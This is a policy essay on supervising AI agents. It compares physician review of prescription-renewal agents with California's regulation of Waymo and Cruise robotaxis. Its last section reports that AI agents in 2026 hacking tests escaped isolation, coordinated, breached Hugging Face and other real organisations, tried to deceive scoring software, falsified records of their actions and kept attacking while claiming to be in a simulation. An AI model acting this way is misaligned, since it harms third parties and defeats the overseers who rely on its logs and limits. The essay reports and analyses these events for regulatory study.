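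A larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants' diagnoses were 73 percent accurate without AI. A good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing some participants which part of the chest X-ray had influenced the model helped little, since accuracy with the biased model still fell by 9.1 points. The AMA's June policy emphasizes explainable AI, but this result suggests that explanations alone won't make doctors good at spotting errors.

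Training may not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received advice without those errors. The first group scored 73 percent and the second 85 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

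The doctors in these experiments had no real patient in front of them, and the researchers planted errors far more often than a good product would make them. So the results show how doctors react to wrong advice, but not how many patients it would hurt. The frequent errors may also have made the doctors seem better at catching mistakes than they would be in practice, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A physician who reviews a good renewal agent's work might see hundreds of correct renewals before a dangerous one. If the same effect applies to reading prescriptions, improving the agent would make its supervisor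 less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

### AI alone and AI with a physician

Even imperfect supervision would be worthwhile if a doctor and an AI together did better than the AI alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, giving 50 physicians up to six difficult written cases each. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those with only their usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. But the researchers had written careful prompts for GPT-4, and the physicians had received no training in using it.

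A second trial by the same group was more favourable to doctors. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, where the best choice often depends on the patient's circumstances. Using GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points. But GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians using it, so the trial gives no sign that the physicians improved on the AI.

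The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did somewhat worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so AI is probably now the stronger partner on more medical tasks than it was at the time of these trials.

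That is a serious objection to requiring a physician's approval for everything. If the agent is the better judge of routine renewals, a doctor who overrides it is more likely to harm the patient than help. But written cases leave out much of what a physician contributes, because the researchers have already gathered the relevant facts. With a real patient, the doctor may pick up some of those facts directly, for example by hearing her wheeze on the telephone.

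Two large studies in real clinics found that people and AI can work well together, and in both the doctor did more than approve the AI's answers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reported on about 106,000 women in Sweden. Ordinarily, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk, and two radiologists read only the riskiest images while one read the rest. This group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and its radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings.

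*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, where the AI checked the clinicians. It ran in the background and alerted them when their notes suggested a mistake. According to physicians who reviewed the records, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped run the study, so independent replication would be valuable. Still, software doesn't get bored, so it may be better suited than a person to watch for rare mistakes.

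### Skill loss after using AI

A physician can supervise an agent only if the physician can still do the work. The AMA's definition of a qualified human depends on this ability, and there is some evidence that using AI weakens it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

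That is a large drop in about three months, and the most striking figure in this literature, but the study did not randomise doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have caused it. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, which could have left doctors more hurried. In that period, they found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients examined with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. If skill loss were the whole explanation, one would expect the AI to have made up for more of it. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas.

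In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88 percent of physicians were concerned about losing skills, and 81 percent already used AI at work, up from 38 percent in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). Those answers measure opinion, and doctors may not notice a gradual decline in their skills. The AMA's August framework calls for education that preserves independent clinical expertise, but doctors would also need regular practice. A clinic could have physicians decide one renewal in ten before they see the agent's answer. This would keep their skills in use and give the clinic an independent measure of how often the agent is right.

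Doctors may also come under pressure to rely on AI. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises the possibility that the standard of care will come to include it. A careful doctor might then have to explain why she ignored the software. Under current AMA policy, nobody should penalise physicians for declining to use AI while the evidence and rules are unsettled.

### Whether doctors are protecting their market

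Critics can easily object that the AMA represents doctors and so has an interest in concluding that only doctors should be in charge. An agent that renews prescriptions competes with office visits that cost far more. The AMA has also fought for years against laws that let nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision, and it uses the same phrase, "scope of practice," for both campaigns.

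Courts have seen professions use safety rules to limit competition. Dentists in North Carolina complained to the state's dental board about nondentists whitening teeth in shopping malls. Most of the complaints were about low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered the whiteners to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession is immune from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A medical board controlled by practising doctors would have to consider that ruling before ordering an AI company to stop offering a service.

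Research on nurse practitioners offers evidence for both sides. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner et al., 2016) found that stricter limits on what nurse practitioners could do raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent, without a detectable improvement in safety. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) found that in the emergency departments of veterans' hospitals, nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 percent longer than physicians' patients and had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions in the next month. So physician supervision can be a costly restriction on simple work and still be worthwhile for complicated work, and the same may well be true of supervising AI.

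The AMA responds that it is protecting patients and their relationship with a doctor. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on AI, told Pierce that letting autonomous agents replace a physician's decisions would break down that relationship. This concern is reasonable for patients who have a regular doctor, but it carries less weight for people who don't, because they have no such relationship to protect.

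Evidence on AI prescribing is limited enough that caution would make sense even if no doctor stood to lose money, so the AMA's argument may be correct even if it is self-interested. The October framework makes an agent's authority depend on evidence, which offers a way to test the AMA's sincerity. If an agent matched physicians on 100,000 prescription renewals in an independently reviewed test, and the AMA still demanded a physician's signature on each renewal, it would have difficulty rebutting the charge of protectionism.

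### When a named physician is a real check

A thorough approval by a physician costs much more than a quick one. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 renewals a year and a physician reviews every one, and that a 30-second review catches half of the dangerous renewals while a five-minute review catches nine in ten. Nobody has measured these rates for renewals, but they illustrate the trade-off between cost and safety.

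| Dangerous renewals | Time per review | Physician hours a year | Dangerous renewals caught | Hours per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 seconds | 833 | 50 of 100 | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 minutes | 8,333 | 90 of 100 | 93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 seconds | 833 | 5 of 10 | 167 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 minutes | 8,333 | 9 of 10 | 926 |

If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, the quick review adds $1.25 to each renewal and the thorough one adds $12.50. Doctronic charges $4. A company at that price could afford the quick review but would lose money on the thorough one, so a law that requires only a physician's approval will mostly produce quick reviews. If an agent makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000, even quick reviews are probably worth paying for, since 17 hours of a doctor's time costs about $2,500 and an asthma attack can kill. If an agent is much safer, the physician would do more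 good by spending those hours on the patients most at risk, as the Swedish radiologists did.

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the health insurer refused more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process helped to pay doctors faster. A physician had signed every refusal, as many state laws require, but the signatures seem unlikely to have protected anyone.

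In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names people in this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the blame lands on the nearest human, who had little control over it. A physician who must approve 120 renewals an hour from a screen that leaves out the inhaler is in this position. The board could discipline her, but her replacement would miss the same things using the same screen.

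A physician can supervise the agent effectively when she has the patient's records, enough time to read them, and the freedom to refuse a prescription renewal without losing pay or falling behind a quota. She also needs to be able to stop the agent, or at least get its developer to fix recurring faults, because otherwise she will keep correcting the same mistakes. A medical board could ask about all of this when it investigates a bad renewal. If the investigation suggests that the clinic is at fault, the board will often have no authority over the clinic's owner, and the AMA's plan does not close that gap.

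A clinic can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Airport security tests screeners by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. A clinic could similarly add invented renewal requests to the queue, some of them dangerous, and count how many of the dangerous ones the physician refuses. The software would keep the invented requests from reaching the pharmacy. Reviewers would see dangerous requests more often, which should help them notice the real ones. A regulator could require the clinic to publish the results. If a physician catches only five of 50 dangerous requests, rather than 45, she is approving the agent's decisions without really supervising it.

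## Driverless cars, where federal law covers the vehicle and states cover the driving

The AMA wants a licensed person in charge of clinical AI. Driverless taxis have no licensed driver on board, so road regulators have already had to supervise driving without one. They started with a division of work much like medicine's. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls of vehicles with dangerous defects. The states license drivers, write traffic laws and punish people who break them.

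NHTSA does much less than the FDA before a product goes on sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which cover things like brakes and airbags. The standards don't include a driving test because states tested the drivers.

### A traffic ticket with nobody to receive it

Once software did the driving, federal and state governments had to decide who the driver was. In 2016 NHTSA told Google, whose self-driving project became the robotaxi company Waymo, that it would treat the software as the "driver" in several federal standards. California's Vehicle Code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. That arguably makes the company the operator, but police had no procedure for ticketing a company over a moving violation. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an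 illegal U-turn and could only report it to the company. A Los Angeles Times story carried by the Miami Herald (2026) said driverless cars had broken the rules and "gotten away with it".

A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law. It also deems the system licensed without requiring it to pass a test, so the licence is not evidence of how well the system drives.

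Parking tickets don't have this difficulty because they go to the car's registered owner. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo's tickets in San Francisco rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025, with another 4,131 by July 19, 2026. The fines since January 2025 came to nearly $1 million, or about five cents for each of the more than one million rides a month that Waymo gives in California. Waymo's service was growing quickly, so the rise in tickets doesn't prove that fines have no effect, but five cents a ride gives the company little reason to change. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that someone filmed a Waymo driving around the city in November 2026 with a ticket still on its windshield.

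### The suspension of Cruise's permits

California regulates robotaxi companies mainly through permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses human drivers, issues one permit for testing cars without a driver and another for deploying them to the public. A separate state commission authorises passenger service.

In August 2023 that commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run a commercial service around the clock in San Francisco. Within days Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. This account comes from the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026),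 a background paper for legislators.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was trying to pull over.

The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds: the vehicles were not safe for public operation, Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety, an act or omission by Cruise had made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and the danger required immediate suspension. The misrepresentation concerned a video of the crash. According to the Assembly committee, Cruise allegedly paused the video before the part in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had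 shared the video promptly and in full.

The suspension had no end date but still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver in the car. Cruise nevertheless halted its driverless service across the country, including in states where the DMV has no authority. In November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after a similar crash. A year later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a driver in California, and General Motors stopped funding the company's robotaxis in December 2024.

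Cruise had a remedy for the software fault about five weeks after the crash, but the damage to its credibility lasted much longer. That damage matters because the DMV relies on companies for most of its information about their cars. A permit lets the state act against a company for dishonesty as well as for faults in its product. Medical boards similarly discipline doctors for falsifying records, even if the treatment was fine.

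### Notices to the manufacturer

A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so California passed AB 1777 in 2024. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The officer can leave the notice with the car's registration papers, hand it to a company representative at the scene or send it to the company's address. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the driving could injure someone and marked the notice for priority review.

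The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix it, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). The notice carries no set penalty. A human driver who collects enough tickets pays fines and eventually loses the licence, but the law sets no number of notices that triggers a penalty for a company.

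Oddly, the company accused of a violation is responsible for delivering the notice to the DMV. The Assembly committee pointed out that police need not send the DMV a copy, and that it was unclear how an officer could check that a notice had arrived. A company that hides a notice risks its permit, but only if someone finds out. Having police send a copy directly to the DMV would be an easy improvement. The DMV does not seem to have published figures on how many notices police have issued since July, so it is too early to judge whether the system works.

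A notice is more like a complaint to a medical board than a traffic ticket. It is probably most useful as information for the DMV. If officers in five cities report the same mistake in one month, the DMV can see that the software has a fault, whereas five tickets to five human drivers would have little in common.

AB 1777 also lets emergency officials direct a whole fleet. When they send a message marking an area to avoid, the manufacturer has two minutes to tell its cars to leave the area or stay out, according to the bill digest on Plural Policy.

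The DMV rewrote its regulations in April 2026. It can now reduce the size of a company's fleet, limit its hours, keep it off certain roads or require a person in the car. Companies must also report each time a car stalls in traffic and someone has to drive it away. Previously the DMV learned of such cases only from social media and the news. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes.

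### School buses and the recall of December 2025

Drivers in every state must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars generally did so until a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had designed the cars to get out of the way of buses, and the release changed how they predicted other vehicles' movements. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove past while children were boarding. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files with NHTSA to start a recall.

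On September 22 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no crashes or injuries and one media report. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably occurred. It planned to examine how the system was designed to comply with school bus laws and how well it followed them. A federal product regulator was investigating whether a driver obeyed traffic laws, which is normally a job for the local police.

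Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that their cars were passing buses more often. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17 but did not file the recall until December 10. The time from the first known incident to the last updated car was 56 days, compared with about three years for a disciplinary case against one California doctor.

Waymo could work that fast because it owns the cars and knows which software each one runs. NHTSA's investigation surely added pressure, though Waymo might have fixed the fault anyway. Waymo's central control of the fleet had also let the software update spread the fault within weeks, which made a quick remedy necessary.

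The violations continued, and the Austin school district counted 19, five of them after a November 5 letter in which Waymo assured the district that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were going to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

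One later violation had a different cause, a mistake by a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent the assistant, in Michigan, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

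On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's software update had adequately addressed school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

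The update may have worked better than NHTSA's finding suggests. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and NHTSA has had nearly a year since then to find more incidents. If, for example, it had counted 20 violations in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 50, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 73 percent. NHTSA has not made the total public, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change. Even so, a lower rate of violations would not excuse a human driver from a ticket for passing a stopped school bus.

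The recall corrected one cause of illegal passing, but traffic law forbids the passing itself, whether it results from a bad prediction or a careless assistant in Michigan. A regulator who wants the illegal passing to stop has to keep counting violations after the update. NHTSA took almost a year to open a formal inquiry into the violations that continued.

### Construction zones and the freeway ban

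The same sequence happened again on freeways, and this time a state used its new powers. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. The company stopped freeway rides in May and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles in June. It began the update on June 16, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of NHTSA's data, and resumed freeway rides later in the year.

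On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Around the same time, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

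Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix and Miami. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it can test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

This restriction was much better suited to the problem than the suspension that Cruise received. The DMV acted within six days of the Burlingame incident and stopped only the driving it was concerned about. Waymo also now has to convince the DMV that its software is ready before returning to freeways, whereas after the June recall it could make that judgment itself.

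| Measure | What prompted it | How fast | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Cruise's permits, 2023 | One crash and the company's account of it | 22 days after the crash | Stopped all Cruise's driverless cars in California |
| Notice under AB 1777 | One violation seen by an officer | Reaches the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Nothing by itself, though the DMV can restrict the whole fleet |
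| School-bus recall, 2025 | Videos, citations and Waymo's own data | 56 days from the first known incident to the last update | Updated 3,067 cars, but violations continued |
| Freeway restriction, 2026 | Repeated entry into construction zones | 6 days after the Burlingame incident | Took all Waymo's driverless cars off California freeways |

### Why prescribing is harder to supervise

Regulators caught these faults quickly because driving happens in public. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing cars, and bystanders film other incidents. Even then, the DMV needed companies to report stalled cars that had blocked traffic. If an agent wrongly renews the violinist's propranolol, nobody sees it happen. She may take the pills for weeks before she has an asthma attack, and the hospital that treats her may not know that software renewed the prescription.

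People can also agree more easily on what counts as bad driving than on what counts as bad prescribing. Whether the bus had its stop arm out is a matter of fact, and Waymo could search its recordings for every case. A prescribing company can search its transcripts for patients who mentioned asthma, but it would need later medical records to find those who have asthma and never mentioned it. Even with all the facts, two careful physicians may disagree about renewing a prescription, as Doctronic's reviewers in Utah sometimes did.

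Federal law has no equivalent for driving of section 396's protection for medical practice, so NHTSA also has more freedom to act. The agency can treat a pattern of traffic violations as a defect in the vehicle. States can act on the same violations, because federal vehicle law generally displaces a state's safety standard only where a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance.

Congress has considered limiting state authority over driverless cars. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating how automated driving systems perform while leaving them in charge of licensing and traffic law. The Senate never voted on it. A House bill introduced in February 2026 under the same name would require developers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and would limit state rules on performance. San Francisco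 took its complaints about Waymo to Washington that July, after traffic jams on Independence Day (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

Both bills would be hard to apply because a driverless car's performance is its driving. A company could argue that a state order keeping its cars off freeways regulates performance, and the state would answer that the order regulates driving. The same dispute would arise over a prescribing agent if Congress gave the FDA sole authority over the agent's performance and left medical practice to the states.

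Medicine could still adopt the fleet-wide correction. FDA recalls already include software corrections, but a regulator could also have a tool like California's two-minute message. If a safety alert warned of a new danger from a drug, an official could order every agent in the state to stop renewing it that afternoon and send those patients to a clinician. The regulator would then have to check that the renewals had stopped, which it could do within a day using pharmacies' records.

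## Break-ins by AI agents during security tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. No agency had the job of approving the tests beforehand or investigating the agents' conduct afterwards. Such tests require no permit, whereas California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because the company needs a permit to run them.

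AI companies run these tests to learn what a model could do for a criminal. Typically they give the model a fictional target and ask it to break in and retrieve hidden text. They often switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have, because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses the task.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested several models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack. About 95 percent of the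 attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of the company's security alerts went off on July 19 and that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. According to California's later complaint against OpenAI, however, the company claims to have learned of the problem only when Hugging Face informed it. On either account, OpenAI found out days after the attack had ended.

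It had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. In early July, the agents' activity disabled an internal system, and the security staff rebuilt it and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the outage did not know what the agents had been using the system for.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

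OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

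Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), far too much for Wijk and colleagues to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. A medical board would not ask a surgeon's assistant to review the records of an operation the assistant had helped perform. The reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

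Still, the investigation was serious. OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data, and METR took no payment apart from free computing worth about $400,000. The report came out 44 days after the attack ended, far less time than California's medical board usually takes to investigate one doctor.

The investigators found that many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents looked for ways to fool the software that would score them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. Among 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Some refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical.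 We won't."

Some agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the scoring software, not people. This is still a problem for anyone who plans to supervise agents, including medical ones, by reading their transcripts, because a transcript is useful to a supervisor only if the agent can't edit it.

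### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the review on July 23, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). A week later it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unreported for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

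All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside contractor. Claude was told in its instructions it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In September Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the first three incidents, in which the models behaved quite differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company shared the fictional target's name. The model then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it later discovered its mistake.

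Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed, then broke into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

Anthropic reran the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes with different evidence, which no medical board can do with a doctor. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model had stopped partly by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. METR could not run similar tests on OpenAI's main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, which protected the public but made the best evidence unavailable.

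The reruns helped change Anthropic's explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It admitted that it should not have used what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but its first explanation was the more comfortable one for the company, and nobody else was in a position to challenge it.

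METR is now investigating these incidents too, and Anthropic voluntarily offered it much better terms than it had at OpenAI. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

### What the tests had and had not shown

Both companies already knew that their models could hack, and the tests were meant to measure that ability. They also had some evidence of how the models behaved under pressure. Anthropic had seen Claude Fable 5 justify fixing prices in a simulated business and then do it, and had seen Claude Mythos Preview search for users' credentials without permission. OpenAI had long known that models sometimes cheat on their tasks.

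But Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal anything this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, which would still be alarming outside a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledges that the models could behave differently on real systems.

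Random checks would not have helped much either. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing a break-in. Break-ins look rare in the records but common in a test that brings them out, and nobody knew before July which test would do that.

A regulator that reviews products before sale might never have seen OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI did not intend to sell it. In medicine, regulation also covers tests. A company that wants to try a risky new device on patients normally needs the FDA's permission and an ethics committee's approval first. OpenAI needed no such permission or approval before it gave an impossible task to a group of agents that were good at hacking.

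### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. California is using a general law because OpenAI has no licence to revoke, like Pennsylvania in its case over a chatbot posing as a doctor. Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

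The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two statutes. One prohibits unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The other statute lets public officials act against a public nuisance, something that unreasonably endangers or disturbs a whole community. Both claims rest on foreseeability. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, and tested them without proper oversight in an environment they could escape from.

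The state wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, and wants the court to order the company to remove the danger and change its practices. The order would matter more than the penalties, because California's unfair competition law allows at most $2,500 per violation. Even if a judge counted each of the 700 attacking agents as a separate violation, the total would be $1.75 million.

In August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and conceded that it should never have happened. The company says it has improved safety since the summer. It now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning in tests of its most capable models. After the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

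These improvements could help OpenAI in court, because a judge can hardly order it to remove a danger that no longer exists. OpenAI could also argue that it could not have foreseen the attack because the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. But the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI could have predicted each flaw. The state's best evidence may be OpenAI's own admissions that a team saw agents breaking the rules in May, and that the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

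The nuisance claim seems harder to win. A public nuisance has to affect the community at large, and the attack hit only a few companies and was over in days. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's reply that a future loss of control could put at risk anything that relies on a computer or the internet. That may well be true, but a court might see it as a reason to pass a law rather than as proof of a public nuisance.

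California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls the law the first of its kind in the country. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could plausibly conclude that a break-in that exposes data fits neither category.

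### Three bills in Congress

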